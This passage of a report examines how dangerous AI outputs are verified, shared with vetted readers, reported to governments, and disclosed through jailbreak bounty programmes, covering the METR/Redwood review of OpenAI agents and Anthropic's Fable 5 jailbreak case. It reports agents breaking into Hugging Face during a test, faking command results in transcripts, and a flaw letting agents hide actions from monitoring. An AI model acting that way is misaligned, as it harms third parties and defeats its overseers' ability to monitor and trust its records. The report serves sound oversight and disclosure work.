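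Suppose a company uses a cheaper model for 10% of its replies, and each check of such a reply has a 1% chance of exposing the substitution. About 3,000 queries would then catch the company 95% of the time (1 − 0.999^3000). In the prototype, the scheme slowed the service by about 1%.

But if the company swapped the model in only one conversation in 100,000, the same 3,000 queries would have a 0.03% chance of detecting it. Such an audit can show that a service generally runs the model it advertises, but it provides little evidence about one particular transcript, which may be the one the company most wants to disown.

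Jin and colleagues propose a scheme, AFTUNE, that comes closer to settling a dispute over one reply. As the model answers, the provider saves some intermediate results and gives the user their hashes. The user can later choose any part of the calculation, and a TEE repeats only that part and compares its results with the saved ones, allowing for rounding. The TEE never has to hold the whole model, and the provider cannot prepare for the check because the user chooses after receiving the hashes. The tester could use this months later to prove where message 6 came from, but only if the provider had saved the data at the time and kept it.

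### Genuine replies that prove little

A signature or attestation on message 6 would still be valid if the tester had supplied the answer in message 5. A proof of origin therefore needs to cover the prompts too, and someone has to read them to check whether they gave the model the answer.

An attested score has a similar weakness. In the toxicity test by Schnabl and colleagues, a second, smaller model decided which replies were toxic. The attestation can show that this model classified the replies, but not that it classified them correctly. Bicakci makes the same distinction for grant applications, where attestation can show that the right model read the unaltered proposal, but not that it judged the proposal well.

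Showing that a model wrote a reply also does not show that the reply's instructions work. Every check described here would still succeed if Model M had written "Set the blue dial to 4".

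## Giving full transcripts to a few readers under restrictions

An expert on the machine has to read message 6 to judge whether 7 is the right setting. The tester can show the expert the message without publishing it. The usual restrictions make it harder for the expert to copy the text or pass it on by accident, but they can't stop the expert from remembering it.

### How restricted access works

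The tester first decides who may read the transcript by checking each applicant's identity, employer, reasons for asking and any stake in the result. Vetting keeps out strangers, but it doesn't help if someone steals an approved reader's account or if that reader later turns dishonest. Some applicants may also be AI agents. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing asked for access to restricted datasets on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. A few of these requests succeeded, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

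Encryption protects the file on its way to the chosen reader. The tester's software encrypts the transcript with a new random key, then encrypts that key with the reader's public key. Only the reader's secret key can undo the second step, so an email provider or an eavesdropper sees only scrambled data. An impostor could have sent the tester a different public key, so the tester must check that the key belongs to the reader, for instance by comparing its hash over the phone. If the tester has published a commitment to the transcript, the encrypted file should also include the secret value r so that the reader can check the hash.

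Encryption doesn't stop a reader from forwarding the decrypted text to anyone. In a viewing room, the reader uses the tester's computer under supervision and leaves without a copy. In a remote session, the file stays on the tester's server and the reader receives only pictures of the screen. The software can block copying and printing, but it can't stop the reader from photographing the screen with a phone.

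Neither arrangement protects short secrets well. Message 6 has ten words, and anyone can remember "7" and "12 minutes" after a glance. A hundred-page laboratory protocol is much harder to memorise.

Some systems display the reader's name across the screen, so a leaked photograph shows whose session it came from. A reader can avoid this by retyping the text. Small differences in wording between the readers' copies would survive retyping, but the altered copies would no longer match the published hash.

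An access log records who opened which file and when. This may deter a leak, but if five readers opened message 6 before it appeared online, the log can't show which of them leaked it. A dishonest administrator can also delete entries, unless the system sends each one to a separate machine that the administrator doesn't control.

Someone also has to notice unusual activity in the records. In March 2026, attackers stole a key from a personal cloud server belonging to a researcher at METR. They used it to run public models for three weeks and spent about $600,000 in credits. METR (2026) says the extra use didn't stand out because its staff were used to heavy traffic and spurious error messages.

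The tester can forbid notes or inspect them before the reader leaves. Inspection catches copied passages, but it also shows the tester what the reader is thinking. These restrictions make mistakes more likely, because reviewers who write their report elsewhere can't look things up. When METR's staff wrote about the OpenAI agents away from OpenAI's offices, they couldn't confirm which agent had given another its task, and they no longer remembered some of the searches they had run.

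After the review, the tester can ask the reader to delete the transcript. Deletion protects against a later theft from the reader's computer. But the reader can't prove that no copy remains, and an automatic backup may hold one the reader has forgotten. The tester still has to keep the original, or nobody could settle a dispute about it.

Many hosts also want to review what an expert reader plans to publish. The expert might write that the wait in message 6 is three times the usual figure, without realising that anyone who knows the usual figure can calculate the actual wait. A review can catch this, but it also lets the host cut criticism, so the two sides should agree beforehand on the permitted reasons for a cut, a deadline for the review, and whether the expert may disclose that something was cut.

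### Datasets available only on application

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virus laboratories. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, developed it with other researchers. They published the results in 2025 but kept the questions and answers off the internet, and they share the dataset on request. Expert virologists scored about 22% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%.

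Publishing hashed answers to the VCT would not have kept them secret. Test-takers pick the correct statements from a list, and a list of ten statements has only 1,024 possible answers. Even with the slow hash that Bricman proposed, one rented processor core could try them all in 17 hours, for less than a dollar.

Restricting the dataset also keeps the test useful. If the questions ended up in a model's training data, the model could score well from memory. Owners of such datasets often add a canary string, a long random code that appears nowhere else. Developers can search their training data for the code and remove any file that contains it. If a model can complete the code from its first few characters, it was probably trained on the file. The canary doesn't help if someone copies the questions without it.

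Outsiders who read a VCT score have to trust SecureBio and its partners to have the right answers and, if a developer ran the test itself, trust the developer to report the score accurately. Any developer with a copy could train a model on it, deliberately or by accident. The test's owners can reduce this risk by running the test themselves through the developer's ordinary service, but the questions will then be in the developer's logs.

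### A trusted reader's own security

A transcript that leaves the tester's hands is only as safe as the reader's computers. METR divides its data into four levels:

- published material
- unpublished results and outputs from public models
- results and outputs from private models, or ones that include a model's hidden reasoning
- highly sensitive company information, such as training methods, release dates and internal incidents

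METR keeps the last two levels behind information barriers, so only some of its staff can see them. It puts keys to models without their usual safeguards on the third level, alongside the outputs of private models. This makes sense for hazardous output, because someone with such a key can reproduce it.

The barriers depend on people putting each file on the right level. In May 2026 METR accidentally exposed a search function on its public transcript website, and a bug let outsiders reach unpublished data. The database behind it was supposed to contain only data from public models, but it also held some from the third level. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug, and METR paid a bounty. Attackers had tried the same function during a wider campaign against METR, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug or read anything private. METR has since moved its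 public websites to separate systems that cannot reach internal data.

### The transcripts behind the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI avoided the risk of storing transcripts elsewhere by bringing the readers to its own offices. In July 2026, agents that were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI gave three outsiders access to the agents' transcripts: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. They reached an agreement on 29 July, and in an update dated the same day, OpenAI (2026) announced that METR and Redwood would publish the terms.

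Under those terms, the researchers could describe the general scope and conditions of their work, and OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from their report. They took no payment, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models for their analysis, a benefit they valued at about $400,000. They had planned to spend two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice and they spent six days there.

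The researchers first worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. They needed a second record to find out how much this selection had missed. OpenAI supplied a copy of a message board the agents had set up, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files. The researchers drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the intrusion, and the researchers could find the writers of only three of those fifteen. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

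OpenAI then supplied another 1,196 transcripts, which it had found with a simple search for agents that used the board, bringing the total to about 1,300. The researchers drew another 100 messages and found the exact action behind 93 of them. They traced six more to an agent in the set without finding the action, and could not trace the last one. With 99 of 100 messages traced to an agent, the Wilson formula from the previous section puts the true share between about 95% and almost 100%. METR concluded that it had transcripts from nearly all the relevant agents but only a little over 90% of their activity on the board, because many transcripts had gaps.

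Other reviewers could use the same check when a company chooses what they see. The check is weaker in this case because OpenAI supplied both the transcripts and the copy of the board. An agent that used neither the board nor any of OpenAI's search terms would have been missing from both. METR found that agents had exchanged some messages elsewhere, though it believed these were a small minority.

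OpenAI withheld several things that would have helped the researchers or their readers:

- **The main model.** About 95% of the agents ran on an internal model that OpenAI had locked away after the incident, reportedly even from its own researchers. The outsiders therefore couldn't ask it questions or rerun the test.
- **The exact times of most actions.** The researchers had to estimate them, and OpenAI supplied 20 real times as a check.
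- **Details of training and scale.** OpenAI cut information about how it had trained and used the main model, along with some figures, to protect its intellectual property.
- **Most of the quoted reasoning.** The private report contained over 100 passages of the agents' reasoning in their own words. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets.

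The researchers also listed what they couldn't verify. OpenAI stated that the transcripts were unredacted, and the researchers saw no sign of cuts, but they had no direct access to OpenAI's systems. The agents had also experimented with falsifying the records. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained command results that an agent had faked. The researchers found only small, obvious tests of this kind, but acknowledged that a better fake might not have shown up in the transcript.

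The researchers had permission to read every transcript in the set, but no person read them all. Many ran to millions of tokens, so the researchers gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model behind the other 5% of the agents in the incident. The analysis agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In The Indian Express article *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous". METR couldn't rule out that the model had deliberately misled it. The analysis ran to well over a thousand pages, and the researchers did not have time to study the results of some searches.

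The agreement with OpenAI excluded some questions from the start. It covered 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from the last week of that period, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May. Before the investigation, METR had called for outside researchers to conduct or at least review inquiries into the most serious AI incidents. The Decoder reports that METR wanted these inquiries to examine the motives behind an agent's behaviour and how training had produced them. The agreement covered the agents' reasoning but not how it arose from training. It also excluded the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs.

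OpenAI reviewed several drafts before METR published the report on 26 August. They agreed on wording to mark the cuts, and METR could say at the top whether OpenAI had removed anything important without a note in the text. METR stated that OpenAI had not removed anything important this way. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the researchers had not seen OpenAI's own report before it was published and that checking its claims was not part of their task.

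### Evaluators who work inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company but belongs to an outside organisation. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting such evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. In October METR and Redwood published the results of a pilot at OpenAI, which took place before both pledges and overlapped with the Hugging Face investigation.

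The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, who could see OpenAI's internal code and documents and talk to some of its technical staff. Someone accompanied the researchers on site, and they worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building. AI companies worry that evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals. These restrictions make it hard to take files, but they don't stop an evaluator who has understood a new training method from explaining it to a rival.

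| | Hugging Face investigation | Embedded pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 29 July to 16 August, with six days on site | 21 July to 11 August |
| Outside researchers | Three | Two |
| Main material | About 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board | Internal code, documents and conversations with staff |
| Public result | A 91-page report | A broad summary of a 61-page private report |
| Could the researchers disclose OpenAI's cuts? | Yes | Not independently |

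The last row matters a lot to readers. The Hugging Face report has visible gaps, and its authors vouch for the rest. Readers of the pilot's summary can't tell whether OpenAI cut nothing or cut the most worrying finding. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

The researchers still found and published serious problems. One flaw could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions out of OpenAI's monitoring system. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, which would have required another visit. The pledges will mean more if the evaluators have a right to return.

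Before the company edits the public summary, evaluators in this position could publish a hash commitment to their private report without revealing its contents. A court or regulator that later obtained the full report could check that it was the version the evaluators had finished. The evaluators would need to negotiate permission in advance.

### Confidential filing with governments

So far, OpenAI has decided whether to give outsiders access, but several laws now require AI developers to report certain incidents to a government. The table covers three US states and the European Union. The EU entry comes from the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

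| Rules | Effective from | What developers must file | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Reports of critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| | | Large developers: summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and reports to the state in writing |
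| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Reports of safety incidents | 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2028 | Reports of critical safety incidents | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| EU code of practice | August 2025 | Reports of serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| | | A report on each model's risks and safeguards | Normally before the model's release in the EU |

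The Illinois law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It also requires a yearly audit by an independent organisation. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from the security project disclose.io, describes the audit requirement as a first in the United States.

These filings can contain much less than a transcript. A California incident report has to give the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description in plain language and whether the incident involved internal use. Message 6 alone would not qualify, because SB 53 mainly covers events that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm, and cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Someone who discovers a dangerous answer in a test would usually have nothing to file. Members of the public can also report critical incidents in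 California, but the state doesn't have to review their reports.

Under California law, developers send their reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services, except that they must report an imminent danger to a suitable authority such as the police. The office can share incident reports with the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, but it must first consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. The state's public-records law doesn't cover incident reports or the summaries of internal risks, so a journalist can't use it to obtain them. From 2027 the office will publish a yearly overview with anonymised totals.

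In New York, the reports will go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services. The state's freedom of information law lets agencies withhold trade secrets and records whose release could endanger someone's life or safety. Under the EU code, companies report to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The AI Act requires these bodies to protect trade secrets and other confidential information.

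Companies must also publish some of their safety documents, but they can redact them. California allows redactions to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing what it removed, and must keep the full text for five years. New York also allows redactions and requires developers to keep the originals. The EU code asks companies to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where needed to assess or reduce serious risks. They can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards, but they must keep the underlying records for at least ten years.

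Keeping the original makes a later check possible, but a company could still alter it. None of these rules requires the company to publish a hash of the full document, which would let an investigator confirm in the fifth year that the text hadn't changed since the company first redacted it.

A confidential finding may also reach one government and not another. OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute privileged access to GPT-5.6 Sol before its public release. The institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks, often within hours, and OpenAI disclosed this in the model's system card. *Policy Pulse* points out that the US cybersecurity agency CISA and American defenders more widely did not have the same access.

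### Nuclear secrets

Sharing a transcript through the ordinary routes can be illegal if it contains classified nuclear information. Under the US Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is "Restricted Data", which is secret from the moment it exists unless the government has declassified it. The Act makes no general exception for information that a private person works out without access to government secrets. If the imaginary machine were a nuclear weapon, message 6 might be classified even though a commercial chatbot wrote it.

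Nobody knows how far a court would extend this. In 1979 a US judge blocked the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information. No higher court ruled on the question. It is even less clear how the law applies to text that a model assembled from public sources.

A tester in the United States who gets such an answer should not email it to an expert, the model's developer or a state agency, even with strong encryption. Only people with the right clearance and a need to know may read Restricted Data, and only on approved systems. The tester can ask the Department of Energy, which is responsible for this information, how to hand over the transcript. The EU code normally requires companies to give the AI Office unredacted model reports, but it lets them remove what national security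 law forbids them to share.

Governments can also classify the standard they use to judge a model. A US executive order from June 2026 told several agencies to design a classified process for deciding when a model's cyber abilities bring it under closer government control. A developer's critics could then learn that a model had met the threshold, but not what the threshold was.

### Whether outsiders can trust the chosen readers

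People who can't read the full transcripts have to trust those who can. The company usually chooses these readers, who may hope to be invited again. METR acknowledges some of this pressure, writing that its work depends on good relations with AI companies and that it worried about discouraging other companies from letting outsiders investigate. These considerations affected its decisions during drafting, editing and redaction, although METR stands by its conclusions.

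One reply is that the readers can publish who they are, who pays them and what they were allowed to see. This helped in the Hugging Face case. The Indian Express criticised OpenAI for dictating the terms, limiting the inquiry mostly to one week and allowing only a few days on site. METR had described these limits in its own 91-page report, so anyone could take them into account. If the terms had been secret, the report would have looked more complete than it was.

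But published terms can't fill the gaps in a review. They can show that the researchers concentrated on one week, but not what the agents did in the others. OpenAI's 38-page report covers the whole two months in less depth, and the outside researchers did not check it. Published terms also can't show whether a reviewer softened a sentence to keep a company's goodwill.

Records that the company doesn't control provide a better check. OpenAI said it ended the investigation period on 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place that day. Hugging Face separately reported cutting off the agents that same day, which matched the transcripts. OpenAI and METR could not have faked that match without Hugging Face's help.

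For a small case like message 6, the tester and Model M's developer could each choose an expert. The experts would read the transcript separately and commit to their verdicts before seeing each other's. If both found that 7 was the right setting, a sceptic would have to believe that both were wrong or that two people with opposite interests had chosen dishonest experts. The drawback is that a second person would know how to start the machine.

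Laws can make access less dependent on a company's goodwill. Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat from Virginia, told The Indian Express that he couldn't be sure the OpenAI incident was unprecedented because reporting such incidents was still voluntary, and he called for it to be mandatory. From 2028, Illinois' yearly audits will at least prevent large developers from refusing all outside scrutiny. But if a company can choose and pay its auditor, the auditor will have the same reason as an invited researcher to avoid offending the company.

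## Reporting to the developer of the model

The new reporting laws rarely cover a single dangerous answer, so a tester with a transcript like the one from Model M will usually report it to the developer. Only the developer can change the filters on a model it runs itself. The developer also decides who may report, how serious the finding is and, in some programmes, whether the tester may ever describe it in public.

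Software companies have long paid outsiders bug bounties for finding security flaws, but paying for jailbreaks is recent. When Anthropic announced a trial of jailbreak bounties in August 2024, Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in a chatbot's output. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak in high-risk areas such as chemical and biological weapons. Participants got access to an unreleased safeguard.

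### Finding the right address

Many companies put their contact details for security reports in a file called security.txt, at a standard place on their website. Anthropic's file leads to a form on HackerOne, a platform that runs bug bounties for many companies. The form is for flaws in Anthropic's websites and servers, such as a bug that lets one customer read another's data. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) excludes adversarial testing of models but invites people to report jailbreaks by email, with enough detail for the company to repeat them. The rules Anthropic posted on HackerOne in May 2026 also exclude jailbreaks and invite reports by email, but give a different address.

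OpenAI's public bounty for safety flaws leaves out most jailbreaks too, including those that make a model use rude language or return information anyone could find with a search engine. It may still pay for a flaw that leads directly to harm and that it can fix with specific steps. Researchers must apply to join its private programmes for certain dangerous subjects, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward*.

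### The biological bounties

Both companies run a private bounty for jailbreaks that get biological information out of their models. Applicants have to pass the company's vetting and sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). They look for a prompt that gets the model to answer the company's own set of dangerous questions.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) asked for one prompt that made the model answer all five questions, starting from an empty chat and without triggering moderation. The first person to succeed would receive $25,000, and OpenAI could pay smaller sums for partial successes. OpenAI (2025) offered the same prize in an earlier round for GPT-5, which had ten questions on biology and chemistry. Ten questions are much harder to clear than five, since a prompt that works on each question 80% of the time, independently of the others, would have an 11% chance of clearing all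 ten on the first try (0.8^10) and a 33% chance of clearing five.

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI (2026) raised the reward to $50,000 and made the programme ongoing. Since 27 July it has covered only GPT-5.6, so a universal jailbreak that works only on an older model no longer earns a reward, even if people still use that model.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers from the model. Anthropic uses an internal rubric to set the payment according to how detailed and accurate the answers are. Accepted participants get free access to a version of Anthropic's most advanced model with the current filters, and may use it only for authorised testing.

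Someone who already has a dangerous answer may have nothing to submit to either programme. The tester in the running example got message 6 by asking Model M a second time, without a jailbreak, and that message answers only one question. A recipe for a chemical weapon would not qualify either, because both companies now describe these bounties as biological. The prompt that produced the recipe might still earn a reward if it also worked on the biological questions.

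In July 2026 Anthropic opened a separate programme for cyber jailbreaks of its model Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the programme's terms as much more open than usual. Anyone can submit a finding without signing an NDA, but Anthropic doesn't pay for submissions.

| Route | Who can use it | What it covers | Highest reward | What the reporter may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biological bounty | Vetted applicants | Universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 | $50,000 | No prompts, outputs or findings |
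| Anthropic's biological bounty | Accepted applicants | Universal jailbreaks of its latest protected model | $35,000 | That the programme exists and that they took part |
| Anthropic's cyber programme | Anyone | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | None | The finding, once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic |
| Anthropic's email addresses | Anyone | Any jailbreak or safety problem | None stated | Unclear |

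### How many companies accept jailbreaks

*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) covers 264 companies that sell AI products, drawn from the research firm Gartner's lists for nine types of AI product. The sample therefore includes many firms that build on other companies' models or sell data analysis tools. The researchers searched security.txt files, bug bounty platforms and the companies' websites for reporting policies, and found no reporting channel at 96 of the companies (36%). Of the 168 policies they found, only 48 mentioned AI flaws.

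They split the AI-related parts of these 48 policies into 422 short passages and sorted them by topic. Two researchers independently sorted the same random sample of 100 passages and agreed closely. One of them then sorted the rest.

According to the paper's summary, companies accept jailbreaks 27% of the time and harmful or unsafe outputs 45% of the time. These are percentages of the mentions of each issue, not of all 264 companies. The researchers found 11 mentions of jailbreaks, of which three accepted them and eight ruled them out, and 22 mentions of harmful outputs, of which ten accepted them. (The body of the paper gives 42% for harmful outputs at one point, but ten out of 22 is 45%.) If one company switched from ruling out jailbreaks to accepting them, the 27% would become 36%. At most three of the 264 companies, or about 1%, explicitly accepted jailbreaks.

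The survey covers policies up to August 2025, so it misses the newest programmes. Ten companies also ran private bounties whose scope only invited researchers could see, and some of these may have accepted jailbreaks.

All nine policies that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports of it. Ten of 14 accepted reports of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page, and nine of ten accepted reports of attacks that copy the model. These flaws harm a customer or the company, but a dangerous answer may harm someone who has never used the product. Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with a public database of AI incidents and found that most real incidents involved the content of a model's output.

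### Why developers exclude jailbreaks

Companies that exclude jailbreaks from their bounties may still encourage researchers to report other AI flaws. Piao and colleagues put Google, Microsoft and Meta in the group that does most to encourage reports of AI flaws, with clear scopes and often their own severity ratings. But according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes.

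The reason given in Google's policy is that a jailbreak only affects the user's own session. This makes sense for a rude reply, which only the person who provoked it will see, but not for weapon instructions, which the user can use outside the session to harm other people.

Meta excludes some flaws because researchers cannot reproduce them consistently. A tester can largely answer this objection by reporting a success rate, like the 18% for Model M, instead of a single transcript.

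The most serious objection is that there may be nothing specific to fix. In July 2024, OpenAI wrote on its page on Bugcrowd, another bug bounty platform, that safety problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often need substantial research. Google likewise argues that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines, and asks users to report them through its products instead. A bounty that paid for every working prompt could cost a lot and leave the underlying weakness in place.

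Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's thumbs-down button, which lets a user label a reply as unsafe, and its form for reporting illegal content, where Google warns that it may not act. They received no acknowledgement after using the button, and neither tool had a place to explain how a jailbreak worked. Google's researchers may therefore not learn from these reports what they need to repair, even if Google is right that the repair takes years.

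SpaceXAI tells people to email model problems to a safety address. Barton-Cooper says he did this in October 2025, sending redacted evidence of chemical-weapon instructions, and got only an automated reply. Someone may have read his message and fixed the flaw without telling him, but a tester who gets no answer can't tell whether it has become safe to publish.

### The Fable 5 case

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong cyber safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defensive work.

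Researchers at Amazon soon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. By Anthropic's account, their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. The US government learned of the Amazon report, though Anthropic doesn't explain how in its account. On 12 June, the government banned foreign nationals from using the model through export controls, which normally limit the sale of sensitive technology abroad. Anthropic shut everyone out because it could not check its users' nationality in real time.

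*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, adds that several other companies had also jailbroken the model. In its account, the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. Anthropic's complaint about the lack of specifics could also be true, if officials expected a shutdown before showing the company enough to judge whether it was necessary.

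Anthropic then spent about two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon. It ran the same tests on other models and found that several weaker ones, including GPT-5.5 and its own Opus 4.8, could identify the same flaws. All eight models it asked to write the demonstration code could do so. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had not given access to any ability unique to Mythos 5.

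The dispute was partly about what counts as a failure. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through, which it calls a safety margin. A minor jailbreak gets a harmless request past the classifiers, a narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic considered the Amazon finding minor. Outsiders could not repeat the test to check this because Anthropic had switched the model off.

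Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that the company admitted the new classifier would also block more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that, in Anthropic's tests, could find the same flaws. The fix may therefore have mainly changed which model answers, leaving users able to learn much the same information.

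The case gives some support to both sides of the argument about fixes. Anthropic blocked one technique in less than three weeks, which suggests that a jailbreak report can give a developer something specific to repair. But the repair made the product worse for honest users, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

### How the severity scale works

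The draft severity scale described in the first section came out of this dispute. Anthropic developed it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners and calls it Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic combines the four counts (capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponization and discoverability) as follows:

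1. Score the capability gain against the tools that attackers already have, including other public models. If the score is zero, stop and rate the finding CJS-0.
2. Score the other three counts.
3. Add up the four scores and convert the total into a level from 0 to 4.
4. Raise the level if the total understates the danger. Nobody may lower it.

The capability score depends on how much expert work the jailbreak saves. A score of 4 means the outputs are as good as a specialist's, or speed up specialists significantly, with severe consequences if misused. If the model produces ten supposed software flaws and only one is real, the score drops, because the attacker still needs an expert to pick it out. Ease of weaponization depends on how skilled the attacker must be at using language models. A jailbreak could therefore help expert hackers a lot and still score low for ease if it takes dozens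 of careful attempts.

Breadth measures how many different targets and types of attack the technique works for. A jailbreak that exposes one particular software flaw scores zero for breadth, however serious the flaw. But graders can raise the final level if the flaw is serious enough, if the developer has no quick fix, or if an attacker could combine the jailbreak with other unfixed problems.

The rule about capability gain matters most. If Anthropic's tests of the other models were accurate, the Amazon finding would probably rate CJS-0, however easy the technique was to find or use. Anthropic has an obvious interest in such a rule, having just lost access to its own customers over a jailbreak, but Amazon, whose researchers found the jailbreak, also helped develop the scale. The rule is also reasonable, since blocking one model achieves little if attackers can get the same help from another.

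However, the rule can hide a growing danger. If one developer released a powerful model with no safeguards, jailbreaks of every comparable model would drop to CJS-0 because attackers could already get the same help from that model. The public would still be less safe than before the release.

0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a company that runs its own jailbreak bounty, uses a different formula:

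```
score = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)
```

BV is the share of tested developers whose models the jailbreak affects, and BM is the share of tested models it affects. RT measures how easily the technique adapts to different subjects, and FD measures how dangerous the outputs are. A jailbreak that works on one of five developers and two of ten models, with full marks for RT and FD, scores 6.8. One that works on all of them but gets half marks for RT and FD scores 7.0. A tester could therefore get a higher score for a mild jailbreak that works on every tested model than for a very dangerous one that works only on one developer's models.

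The 0DIN formula leaves out how the result compares with existing tools, and the CJS scale leaves out how many companies the technique affects, so a tester who sent the same finding to both could get very different ratings even if neither grader made a mistake.

Published criteria at least let a tester predict and dispute a rating. Anthropic also lists the cyber tasks that Fable 5's filters are supposed to block, so a tester can check whether an answer counts as a failure before reporting it. It has published nothing comparable for its biological bounty, where it judges submissions by its "sole criteria and discretion". A detailed biological rubric could help attackers by showing which steps experts consider most important. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want criteria detailed enough for a specialist to tell whether a submission qualifies. They also propose an appeal to an independent expert. A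 company that overruled the expert would need approval from its leadership and would have to include the case in its published statistics.

### From submission to fix

Under its HackerOne rules, Anthropic acknowledges a security report within three business days and promises its best efforts to finish the investigation promptly. The rules set no deadline for a fix and do not cover jailbreaks. For the most severe cyber jailbreaks, Anthropic has promised to start adding temporary protections as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock.

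In the vendor survey, 65% of the policies that mention AI give some timetable for a response, but a response may not include a fix. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several large developers before release, and he has personal contacts at others. Even so, he and Barton-Cooper write that companies dispute the severity of findings, set their own timetables and don't guarantee that they will act. An outsider who emails a shared inbox probably has even less influence.

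Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that some companies may ignore reports on purpose. Acknowledging a danger creates a record that someone harmed later could use in court to show negligence. Legal scholars warned about this incentive in 2024. The motive is plausible, but a company might also fail to reply because its safety team is overworked, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave offer no evidence that a particular company ignored a report to avoid creating a record.

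### Secrecy before and after a fix

Almost nobody in this debate wants testers to publish a working jailbreak before the developer has blocked it. Secrecy also keeps attackers from seeing the developer's test questions and learning from them what its experts worry about.

The disagreement is about what testers may disclose after they report. Participants in Anthropic's biological bounty may not reveal a jailbreak without the company's consent, even after Anthropic has fixed it. They also may not discuss the filters, the model or the other participants. OpenAI's NDA covers all prompts, outputs, findings and communications. Neither company's public description of its terms gives an end date for the secrecy.

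A fixed jailbreak may still be dangerous because it could work on older versions or other companies' models, or help an attacker design the next one. That is a good reason to withhold the prompt, but a weaker reason to withhold the fact that someone found a universal jailbreak and that the developer took two months to block it. If a company announced that nobody had broken its safeguards, a bounty participant who had broken them would need the company's permission to contradict it.

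The restrictions are also one-sided, since Anthropic may store, share and publish whatever participants submit, indefinitely and without owing them anything further. A tester could publish a hash commitment to the transcript before applying, which would later prove that the finding predated the application. But Anthropic's public summary of its terms makes no exception for jailbreaks that a participant found before joining, so the tester might still need permission to reveal the transcript to anyone else.

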